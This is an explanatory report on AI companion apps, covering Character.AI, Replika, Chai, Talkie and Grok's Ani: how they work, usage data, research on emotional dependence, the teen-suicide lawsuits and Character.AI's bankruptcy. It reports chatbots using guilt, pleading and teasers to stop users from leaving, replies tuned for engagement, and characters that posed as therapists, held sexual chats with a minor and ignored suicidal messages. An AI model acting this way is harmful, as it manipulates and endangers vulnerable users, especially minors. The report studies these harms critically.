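# AI companion apps: Character.AI, Replika and the backlash

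## What companion apps are, how they work and how much they are used

AI companion apps let people hold long, personal conversations with a computer program that plays a friend, a partner, a therapist or a film character. Replika, which opened to the public in 2017, is the oldest of the well-known Western apps. Companion apps became popular after 2022, once large language models (AI systems trained on text to write replies by predicting what comes next) had made the conversations fluent. By 2025 two of the biggest services, Character.AI and Talkie, each reported about 20 million monthly users, many of them young. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users followed, then fines and new state laws. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026.

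A companion chatbot is an AI program built to sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. The personality it plays is called a character. General assistants such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model, but companies build a different product around it. People use an assistant to get something done, so a wrong answer is a failure. A companion has a name, a backstory and a way of speaking, and it sends personal messages, such as a question about how the user's job interview went. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI describes the product as designed for interactive entertainment and not optimised for factual accuracy.

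Companies and regulators describe these services differently. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, identifies them by what they are marketed for, which is friendship, emotional support or romance. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, told investors in its draft listing prospectus that it runs an "entertainment platform" with emotionally responsive characters. The label matters in law because California's definition of a companion chatbot determines which companies must follow the state's rules for them.

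Companion apps also overlap with assistants. Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app in February 2023, and people went to it for company as well as for practical help such as recipes. Within two months, 150 million people had sent it more than 10 billion messages, according to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*.

### How a character writes back

Character.AI users can create a character without programming by filling in a name, a description and some example dialogue. For example, a user who wants to talk to Bogdan, the night porter of a half-empty seaside hotel, might describe him as sixty-one, nosy and a sore loser at chess. A greeting opens every new chat and sets the scene and tone. Bogdan's might have him look up from a crossword and ask why the guest is awake at three in the morning.

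Sample dialogue shows the model how a character talks better than a description does. If the user writes an exchange in which a guest complains about a cold radiator and a character called Bogdan replies with a long story about the boiler, the model can continue the pattern of long, evasive answers in slightly off English. Once the user publishes the character, strangers can talk to Bogdan too.

Now the user types that she has failed her driving test again. The app combines Bogdan's description, greeting and sample dialogue with the recent messages into one long text, adds her new message at the end, and passes it all to the model. The model calculates which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Some sympathy followed by a story about Bogdan's own driving examiner is a likely continuation of that text,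 so the user sees something like that. There is no separate Bogdan program. The same model can write for millions of other characters, and it writes as Bogdan because of the text at the top.

Filters check both what the user types and what the model writes. In December 2024, amid lawsuits, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s with a filter for each. Some users complained that the characters had lost their personality as a result. Character.AI has also let users rate each reply from one to four stars. A rating mostly affects that character, but it also influences how the service selects replies in general. A company can use this selection to tune replies for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the app.

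Chatting with a character doesn't change the model's trained settings, so the model itself keeps nothing of the conversation. Instead, the company's servers store the chat log, and the app sends the latest part of it to the model with every new message. Once the log outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the oldest messages drop out. A character that used the name of the user's sister in March may then ask for it in May. Apps can partly compensate by saving short notes about the user and adding them to the text each time, though notes preserve names and exam dates better than a running joke.

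How much text fits in a model's context window depends on both engineering and money. MiniMax launched a model in June 2025 with a context window of up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. But with more text, each reply needs more compute, the processing power (mostly rented chips) that a company pays for, so companies ration it. Character.AI's paid tier includes a longer memory. In February 2026, unannounced token limits at Chai, a rival app, froze the conversations of both free and paying users, and some subscribers reported being locked out for up to a week.

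### Five products

Luka, a startup co-founded by the Russian-born journalist Eugenia Kuyda, released Replika in November 2017. Luka's earlier chatbot recommended restaurants. After a friend died in 2015, Kuyda built a chatbot from the friend's text messages, and Kuyda says Replika grew out of it. Each Replika user names and shapes one companion, while later apps offer a catalogue of them. In the free version, the companion is a friend. Subscribers can also choose a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Among paying users, 60% have described the relationship as romantic, which partly explains the anger when Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023.

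Chai came next, in 2021. Its founder, William Beauchamp, is a former quantitative trader who started on the prototype in Cambridge, England, and moved the company to Palo Alto in 2022. Users swipe through a feed of characters that other users have made, a format borrowed from short-video services. Chai first ran on GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, and later trained its own models on user feedback. It also blends several models within a single conversation, so a character's replies may not all come from the same model. Advertising pays for free use, and Chai also sells subscriptions. In January 2026 it began requiring users in countries it ranks as "low tier" to subscribe, which Beauchamp attributed to rising compute costs.

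Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google chose not to release. Shazeer told an interviewer in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. The Commonwealth of Kentucky quotes the interview as evidence of recklessness. (The state's chronology is muddled, though: it has the founders leaving Google after a public row over LaMDA in June 2022, and also dates their company to 2021.)

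Character.AI opened its public beta on September 16, 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT, and released its mobile app in May 2023. It stood out for the size of its library, which reportedly had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, including celebrities, historical figures and cartoon animals. Chatting is free. Most of the revenue comes from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Subscribers get extras such as voice calls and can skip the waiting room at busy times.

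In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas and took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. Press reports put the price at about $2.7 billion. In such a deal, the buyer gets the people and know-how without acquiring the company, which keeps its users and expenses. Character.AI continued under new management and stopped developing its own models. PYMNTS counts at least six similar deals since early 2024 and reports that the remaining startups have often struggled.

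Talkie belongs to MiniMax, which also develops the models that run it. The company offers Talkie abroad and a sister app, Xingye, in China, and reports figures for the two together. They had no users in 2022 and 10.4 million by the end of 2023. MiniMax markets the product on its mix of media more than on text alone, and its sources of revenue differ from Character.AI's. In the first nine months of 2025, the two apps brought in $18.8 million. Advertising supplied 60% of this, down from 75% in 2024, while subscriptions supplied 35% and in-app top-ups the rest. MiniMax does not depend on companion apps. Its total revenue for 2025 was $79 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and in the first nine months of that year its video generator, Hailuo AI, earned almost as much as Talkie and Xingye.

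The last of the five is part of a general assistant, Grok. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added companions to the Grok app in July 2025, initially for paying subscribers. The best known is Ani, a young woman drawn in a Japanese animation style. She has a moving body and a voice, whereas the older apps began with a text box. A visible affection score rises as the user talks to her, and higher scores unlock more intimate behaviour.

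### How many people, and for how long

Companies publish whichever usage figure makes them look best, and these figures measure different things. The total number of accounts includes people who tried the app briefly and never returned. The number of monthly active users, people who open the app at least once in a month, is much smaller.

| App | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
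| Replika | January 2018 | 2 million | Total users to date |
| Replika | August 2024 | over 30 million | Total users to date |
| Replika | 2025 | over 40 million | Total users to date |
| Character.AI | May 2023 | 1.7 million | Installs in the mobile app's first week |
| Character.AI | January 2024 | 3.5 million | Daily visitors to the site |
| Character.AI | February 2025 | 20 million | Monthly active users (PYMNTS) |
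| Talkie and Xingye | September 2025 | 147.1 million | Devices and accounts to date (MiniMax) |
| Talkie and Xingye | January to September 2025 | 20.1 million | Average monthly active users (MiniMax) |

The Talkie rows show how much the two measures can differ. MiniMax had counted seven devices or accounts over the product's life for every one active in an average month. It added 51 million new ones in those nine months, but the monthly average was only about 5 million above the 2024 figure, so most people who tried the app can't have stayed. MiniMax says it counts a device as active if it performs one action in a month, and that one person with two devices may be counted twice. The figure of 27.6 million sometimes given for Talkie covers all of MiniMax's consumer products.

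The claim that Character.AI has 20 million active users deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Kentucky put the number at "over 20 million" in a complaint filed in January 2026, citing September 2025 information from DemandSage, a website that compiles statistics. The same number was already in use for February 2025. Between September 2025 and the filing, Character.AI closed open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a character, to under-18s. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of how many people were using the service when Kentucky sued. Kentucky also says that 180 million people visit the website each month, which is hard to reconcile with 20 million active users unless the larger number counts visits.

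How much time people spend on the apps is even less clear. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports an average of 80 minutes a day, a figure from Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand. That would put it just behind YouTube (84 minutes) and ahead of Instagram (70). But Kentucky's complaint cites an August 2025 magazine article that says users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting with the characters. With 20 million monthly users, that is about 100 minutes each per month. If all 20 million chatted for 80 minutes a day, the total would be 48 billion minutes a month.

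Anand's average may cover only the people who open the app on a given day. Even then the figures don't fit together well, because 2 billion minutes a month is enough for only about 830,000 people at 80 minutes a day, and the site already had 3.5 million daily visitors in January 2024. Either the 2 billion figure leaves out a lot of the traffic or the 80-minute figure describes a core of heavy users. The second seems more likely, and in any case 80 minutes should not be treated as typical use.

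Chai has fewer users, though they seem to come back to it. Beauchamp has claimed more than 1.4 million daily users. Nobody outside xAI can easily tell how many people talk to Ani, because Grok's download figures also include people who use it for other things, such as checking the news.

The blurred line between companion apps and general assistants also complicates surveys of teenagers. The most quoted survey, by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, polled 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. However, its definition let teenagers count general assistants such as ChatGPT if they used them for personal conversation. The Pew Research Center asked about named products that autumn, and about 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, compared with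 59% for ChatGPT.

Those two results are compatible. Many teenagers have at some point chatted with an AI as if it were a person, while a much smaller group, roughly one in eleven, uses the best-known app made for the purpose. Australia's online-safety regulator later surveyed nearly 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used "an AI chatbot or companion", a category that would include using a chatbot for homework. Among the children who used companions specifically, one in five did so every day.

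*State of AI Apps 2026*, a report from the app-data firm Sensor Tower (Ma, 2026), estimates that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for early 2023. That was about 8% of mobile revenue from all generative AI apps. Digital Today, using Sensor Tower's data, reported that companion app revenue rose about 30% from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any type of generative AI app. Revenue has grown faster than the number of users, which Ma takes as a sign that more of the demand is turning into payment.

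The $150 million understates companion apps' revenue because it counts only purchases made inside mobile apps, leaving out web subscriptions and the advertising that supplies most of Talkie's income. It probably also excludes spending on Ani, because Sensor Tower treats Grok as an assistant. But Character.AI spent more on computing than it took in. Its computing costs were $56.1 million between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of a little over $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

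## How the apps hold attention, and whether users become dependent

Companion apps that carry advertising earn more when people stay longer, and apps that sell subscriptions need people to come back. Chai's staff have published a detailed account of how they pursued both. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose more engaging replies and reports a test of it on the app's users.

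The method adds a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies so that the app can show the highest-scoring one. Paying people to label millions of training examples as engaging or dull would be slow and expensive, so the team took the labels from users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, and as a failure if the conversation soon ended or the user pressed the button for a different reply. Chai had 50 million partial conversations to draw on.

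Suppose a guest tells Bogdan, the night porter, that she can't sleep. The language model writes four replies, and the reward model estimates how likely each one is to keep her talking. Advice to try warm milk might score low. The first half of a story about the last guest who couldn't sleep in that room might score high, so the app shows her only the story. Choosing among replies this way doesn't change the language model itself.

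In a thirty-day test, the team gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model. One version learned both from whether people kept writing and from their requests for a different reply. Compared with the plain chatbot, it made conversations 17% longer and increased the number of users still active on day 30 by 30%. The replies that prolong conversations apparently differ somewhat from those that bring users back. A version that learned only from whether people kept writing lengthened conversations by 24% but improved retention by just 12%. One that learned only from requests for a different reply changed conversation length by just 4% but improved retention by 25%.

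These figures are dated, because Chai got them with GPT-J before it trained its own models, but the choice of labels is less so. The labels don't distinguish between people who kept writing out of delight, worry or politeness, and the tests did not measure how people felt afterwards.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

Some users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which signals to the app that it is about to lose their attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

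The researchers then tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user's side of the conversation was simulated. Two people judged whether each reply used an emotional tactic to delay the user.

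| App | Goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, excluding Flourish, a wellness app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made the user feel guilty, hinted at something worth staying for, or ignored the goodbye. In some, the character grabbed the user's arm.

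The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies. Clingy goodbyes are common in romantic fiction, and a language model could produce them without being told to. Chai, which published its method of tuning for engagement, also had the lowest rate of the five, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on such tuning. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid these replies if it wants to.

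To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told that Jessie had "one more thing" to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who received a plea that Jessie existed only for them stayed for 42 seconds.

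Curiosity explained the effect of the teasing reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, but enjoyment explained none of these effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, as did one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

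Staying an extra 80 seconds does not show dependence, and the users had not talked to Jessie before. In a later experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange and rated the company behind it. Pleading and arm-grabbing replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The teasing reply, which had held people longest, did no measurable damage to the company. This result is more worrying because customers' displeasure will not do much to discourage companies from using that reply.

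### When Replika changed its companions

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users who had treated the companion as a partner found that it no longer behaved like one, and many wrote about it on Reddit. De Freitas co-wrote a study of those posts and reviews it in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). After the change, Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language associated with poor mental health. Some wrote that the companion's personality had gone entirely. Replika users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure were the most likely to long for the old version.

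The same researchers asked active Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion. The users expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who were asked a similar question ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users are, and users' predictions of how much they would grieve for a chatbot may be wrong. This report defines emotional dependence as distress when the chatbot is missing, together with the displacement of other people. The Replika posts still document the distress well, but displacement is much harder to observe.

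### Trials that assign people a chatbot

Several experiments have found that AI companions relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In studies that De Freitas co-wrote, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In a week-long version, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day with a companion based on GPT-4. They felt less lonely after the sessions, but the relief did not build up over the week. The companions seem to have helped mainly because people felt heard.

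Two longer experiments in De Freitas's review complicate this. Over six weeks, college students who received a wellness companion reported better well-being and less loneliness than students who received nothing, but the difference could have come from having any new daily activity. In the other experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

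The trial that best fits the question, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the 155 who finished showed no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health, a measure of how satisfied they were with their relationships and community. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

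Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked who had carried on. Of those who answered, 62% of the word-game players were still playing or had continued for a while, compared with 22% of the Replika users. This is good evidence that Replika does not hook just anyone who tries it. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers paid them to use one. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because many people already play them every day.

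MIT and OpenAI ran a much larger trial, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise. It assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, by text or voice, on personal or impersonal topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable.

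This trial often comes up in arguments about companion apps, but it supports weaker conclusions than people want to draw from it. It tested ChatGPT, which is a general assistant. Every participant used it, so the trial can't show whether loneliness would have changed without a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned a topic and a type of voice, but they chose how much extra time to spend. The link between long sessions and dependence is therefore only a correlation, and loneliness could have caused the long sessions.

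In a smaller five-week trial, 89 people used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Pi for social and emotional conversation, while 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Studies of people who chose a companion

The findings are worse for people who already use these apps. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom donated chat logs. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than the rest, and the gap was wider among heavy users and among those who confided the most.

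Heavy use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, but not in the analysis of donated chats. Heavy users include both people who spend hours on a pirate adventure and people who spend them asking for comfort, so limits on time alone could miss the people at risk. The survey captured only one point in time. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues state that unhappiness may lead to the use rather than follow from it. Their main model, which included age and relationship status, explained only about 14% of the differences in well-being.

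In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to cause and effect. They collected what 1,984 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared them with similar people who posted about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants, or about neither. Posts that a classifier marked as lonely rose by 63% to 106% relative to the three comparison groups, and posts marked as suicidal rose by 28% to 52%. A second statistical method also showed increases, but much smaller ones. The Replika users also wrote more about other people.

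There are three reasons to treat these findings with caution. The classifier analyzes what people write, which may not reflect how they feel. Someone may also join a Replika forum because a marriage has just ended, and matching people on the previous year's posts would not catch that. Finally, the researchers identified users from forum posts that began in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play, so some of the distress they measured may be a reaction to that change rather than an effect of using the app.

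The most direct study of dependence, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding conversations that consisted only of role-play. It found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance in 63% of them. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a real companion, as when a user asked a character about its "life as a spy", followed by sharing details of private life, but neither of these behaviours is dependence.

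The stronger signs were rarer. In 16 conversations, users sought comfort from the chatbot in a way the researchers coded as emotional dependence. In 13, they let it judge an emotional matter, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship, and in five they suggested they had no need to talk to anyone else. The researchers saw harm connected to the relationship with the chatbot, mostly negative emotions or dependency, in 10.5% of conversations. Just five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed signs of overreliance.

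### Why the results seem to disagree

That concentration could explain why the trials and the surveys seem to disagree. A companion could be harmless or pleasant for most people and damaging for a small group. If 3% of users became seriously dependent, the Replika group in the 21-day trial, which had 78 people at the end, would have included about two of them, too few to shift the average. Three weeks may also be too short for dependence to show. Nearly half of the Character.AI users in Zhang's survey had been on the service for over a year.

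The other explanation is that lonely people choose the apps. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. A survey of such users at a single point in time will find unhappiness whether the app is making it worse, easing it or having no effect. Users also bring their own habits of attachment. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion users a plain chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. By the third week, users' perceptions of it were becoming more like their perceptions of their own companions. If users respond similarly to a generic chatbot, the app's design can't be the whole explanation.

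The best argument for companions is what users say they get from them. One man told Yuan and colleagues that the chatbot "responds instantly and never judges", which helped him reflect when he was under stress. Another, whose partner had died, talked to a character who reminded him of her. Other people use companions to practise conversations they find difficult. Of the 1,006 students, 30 volunteered that Replika had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened to them otherwise, but it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts, since someone awake and frightened at 3am often has nobody else to talk to.

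Critics reply that the same qualities make companions a poor substitute for people. Unlike a friend, a companion is always available, needs no help in return and usually approves, so a user who is wrong about a quarrel may hear only that they are right. In Zhang's survey, companionship from a chatbot did not appear to make up for having few close friends. Some of those users also described excessive use and withdrawal from other people, alongside better moods and less loneliness. The company earns money when users return, whatever their reason.

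De Freitas is also concerned that companions that act hurt or needy may draw on people's instinct to give care as well as their wish to receive it. Users could then withdraw from friends because they feel responsible for the chatbot. This is plausible, but so far it is only a prediction.

The commercial argument is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on proof that companions harm the average user. Chai optimised for continued conversation, and the farewell experiments show that people can keep talking without enjoying it. The evidence is consistent with displacement but does not establish it. We would learn far more from a year-long trial than from another survey. The trial would follow lonely people who wanted an AI companion and give some of them human company instead.

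### What is known about teenagers

Much less is known about minors, although they are at the centre of the lawsuits. The Replika trial, the Character.AI survey and the study of donated conversations all recruited only adults. The information on teenagers is mostly about how they use chatbots.

In the Common Sense Media survey, which defined companions broadly, 13% of teenagers used one daily. About 18% had used one to practise social interactions and 12% for emotional or mental health support. A third had chosen an AI over a person for a conversation about something important or serious, and 31% found talking to an AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends. These figures don't show whether the teenagers were better or worse off. A shy 14-year-old who rehearses asking someone to a dance is using an AI very differently from one who has stopped seeing friends.

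Teenagers may be at greater risk. De Freitas notes that adolescents' sensitivity to social signals develops faster than their impulse control, which could make a pleading character harder for them to leave. Audits have also found that companion apps often respond badly to users who mention depression or self-harm. But nobody has repeated the farewell experiment with teenagers, and an ethics board would probably not approve a trial that assigned 14-year-olds to a romantic chatbot. Researchers could learn more from the companies' chat logs if they can match the logs with users' ages and how those users fared over time.

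## Character.AI from the first lawsuit to bankruptcy

The first death that newspapers widely linked to a companion app was that of a man in his thirties. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that he had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He had become desperate about climate change, and his widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. In response, Chai added a message that directs users to help when they mention suicide. One of its co-founders told the news site Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of the free model Chai used, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional and engaging.

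Nineteen months later, a mother in Florida asked a court to hold a company responsible for that kind of tuning.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy from Orlando, started using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She named Character Technologies (the company's legal name), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent, Alphabet.

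Garcia alleged that Sewell had become dependent on the app's characters, especially one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, characters had sexual conversations with him, and one posed as a psychotherapist. She also alleged that when he wrote about suicide, a character kept talking and later raised the subject again. Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human and to keep children engaged by "supplanting the actual human relationships" in their lives. The company contested her claims, which never went before a jury.

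Garcia sued over the app's design because suing over a character's words would have been harder. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects most speech. Product liability law, which holds makers responsible for harm caused by defective products, offered a way around some of these protections. Under strict product liability, a family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Garcia pointed to features that the company could have changed without censoring anyone's opinions. For example, it did not check users' ages, and it let characters claim to be real people.

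The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. It argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words, whether a person or a machine wrote them. It compared the suit to earlier ones that courts had rejected, which blamed suicides on rock songs or Dungeons & Dragons.

In May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model count as expression. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. Google remained a defendant. Conway dismissed one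 claim, that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, though many headlines suggested a broader ruling. The company could have raised the speech defence again later, and other courts don't have to follow her decision.

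Calvert thinks the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If higher courts agree, most negligence claims would probably fail, because families would have to meet the Supreme Court's very demanding test for incitement to violence. Supporters of protection argue that readers have rights too, and that a government that could punish a chatbot's sentences could control what people read. Opponents argue that nobody at the company chose or meant those sentences.

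Conway's distinction between design and ideas would also have been hard to apply at trial. A character telling a 14-year-old that it loves him is a statement, but it may also result from how the company built the app. Plaintiffs have a better case if a company scores replies by how long they keep people talking, as Chai did, because that choice has nothing to do with any message. A defendant could respond that magazine editors also choose what to print based on what sells.

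### More families sue, and the company bars minors from chatting

Two Texas families sued in December 2024, over a 17-year-old boy with autism and an 11-year-old girl. According to their complaint, the boy had complained about limits on his screen time, and a character replied that it understood why some children kill their parents. His mother, who testified at the same Senate hearing as Doe (2025), said he had developed daily panic attacks, stopped eating and withdrawn from his family. She also said the company had pushed the case into arbitration, citing terms he had supposedly accepted at 15 that capped its liability at $100.

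In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, filed another wrongful-death suit. Juliana had died in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents alleged that she repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts, and that the app neither directed her to help nor ended the conversation. A claim like this is less vulnerable to the speech defence because it concerns a missing safeguard more than what the character wrote.

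Character.AI changed the app in stages. On the day Garcia's suit became public, the company announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It introduced the separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and an optional weekly activity report for parents in March 2025. A 14-year-old could still talk to a character for hours, and the company relied largely on users to give their real age.

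In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced a bigger change. It would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as those for making videos and interactive stories. The company also introduced age checks that went beyond asking for a birthday. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these steps "more conservative than our peers".

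That described the ban fairly, but the company had spent a year in litigation before it acted. Phasing out the chats was sensible, given how badly some Replika users took the overnight change to their companions in 2023. Some teenagers lost something they valued, and there is little evidence about how they fared afterwards.

### Settlements with families, then suits by states

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with the families, including Garcia and Juliana's parents, on undisclosed terms. The company and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represented the families, issued a joint statement praising Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The law firm had accused the company of contributing to children's deaths, so its praise probably reflects the negotiations more than the app itself.

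The cases settled before a trial could decide liability. As Calvert points out, courts still have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. They must also decide, in each case, whether the chatbot caused a death that may have had several causes. A trial would have produced evidence on causation that user surveys cannot, such as a teenager's full chat history and testimony from people who knew him.

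States had also begun their own cases. Kentucky sued the company and both founders in state court in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. A state suing over a deceptive product doesn't need to prove that the product caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Several other states had been investigating since Garcia's suit. They found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

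### What sank the company

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026. Under this US bankruptcy procedure, a company keeps running while a court supervises its debts or sale. Chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The next day, Adams filed a sworn declaration about the company's finances, which lets readers compare the legal trouble with the operating costs.

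Compute cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. These figures come from 404 Media's reporting on the declaration, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. If the company had the often-quoted 20 million monthly users, it spent 50 cents per user per month on compute in 2025 and earned at most 27 cents.

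That calculation combines figures from different years and probably overstates the number of users. Adams counted about 12 million monthly users, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The $5.3 million was the revenue for August 2026, and by then compute costs had fallen to an average of about $7 million a month. On those figures, each user cost 58 cents a month and brought in 44 cents, a loss of 14 cents rather than 23.

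Adams also put average use at 120 minutes a day. If that held every day of the month, 58 cents paid for about 60 hours of conversation, or roughly a penny an hour. This average, like the earlier 80-minute figure, may not describe typical use. Still, conversations were clearly cheap to provide, and the company earned even less from them.

Character.AI's finances were improving. Monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which began in mid-2025, grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in just over a year. The company cut its compute bill by renting cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of building its own. Revenue peaked nine months after the ban on minors' chats, so the ban does not seem to have caused the collapse, although revenue might have grown faster without it.

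Even so, the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Compute and staff had averaged about $9.5 million a month that year, $4.2 million more than August's revenue. Other costs, including lawyers and marketing, made up the rest of the loss, roughly $4–5 million. Without any legal bills, the company would still have lost millions every month. Koebler (2026) similarly concludes in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that legal costs contributed, but the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

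However, AI companies can lose money for years while investors keep funding them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have lost far more than Character.AI did. The lawsuits hurt Character.AI more by deterring potential buyers and partners than through legal fees. From August 2025, an investment bank approached about 28 of them and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. The others liked the product but said "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great", according to a banker's declaration quoted in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026).

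The banker had a reason to stress this, because he was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough. Potential buyers may also have blamed the lawsuits out of politeness when the company's finances were what put them off. But later events support the banker's explanation. A buyer in bankruptcy can generally take a company's assets free of most old claims, and within two months of the filing rival bidders were competing for the app. The price will have helped too, since it was low for a company that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023.

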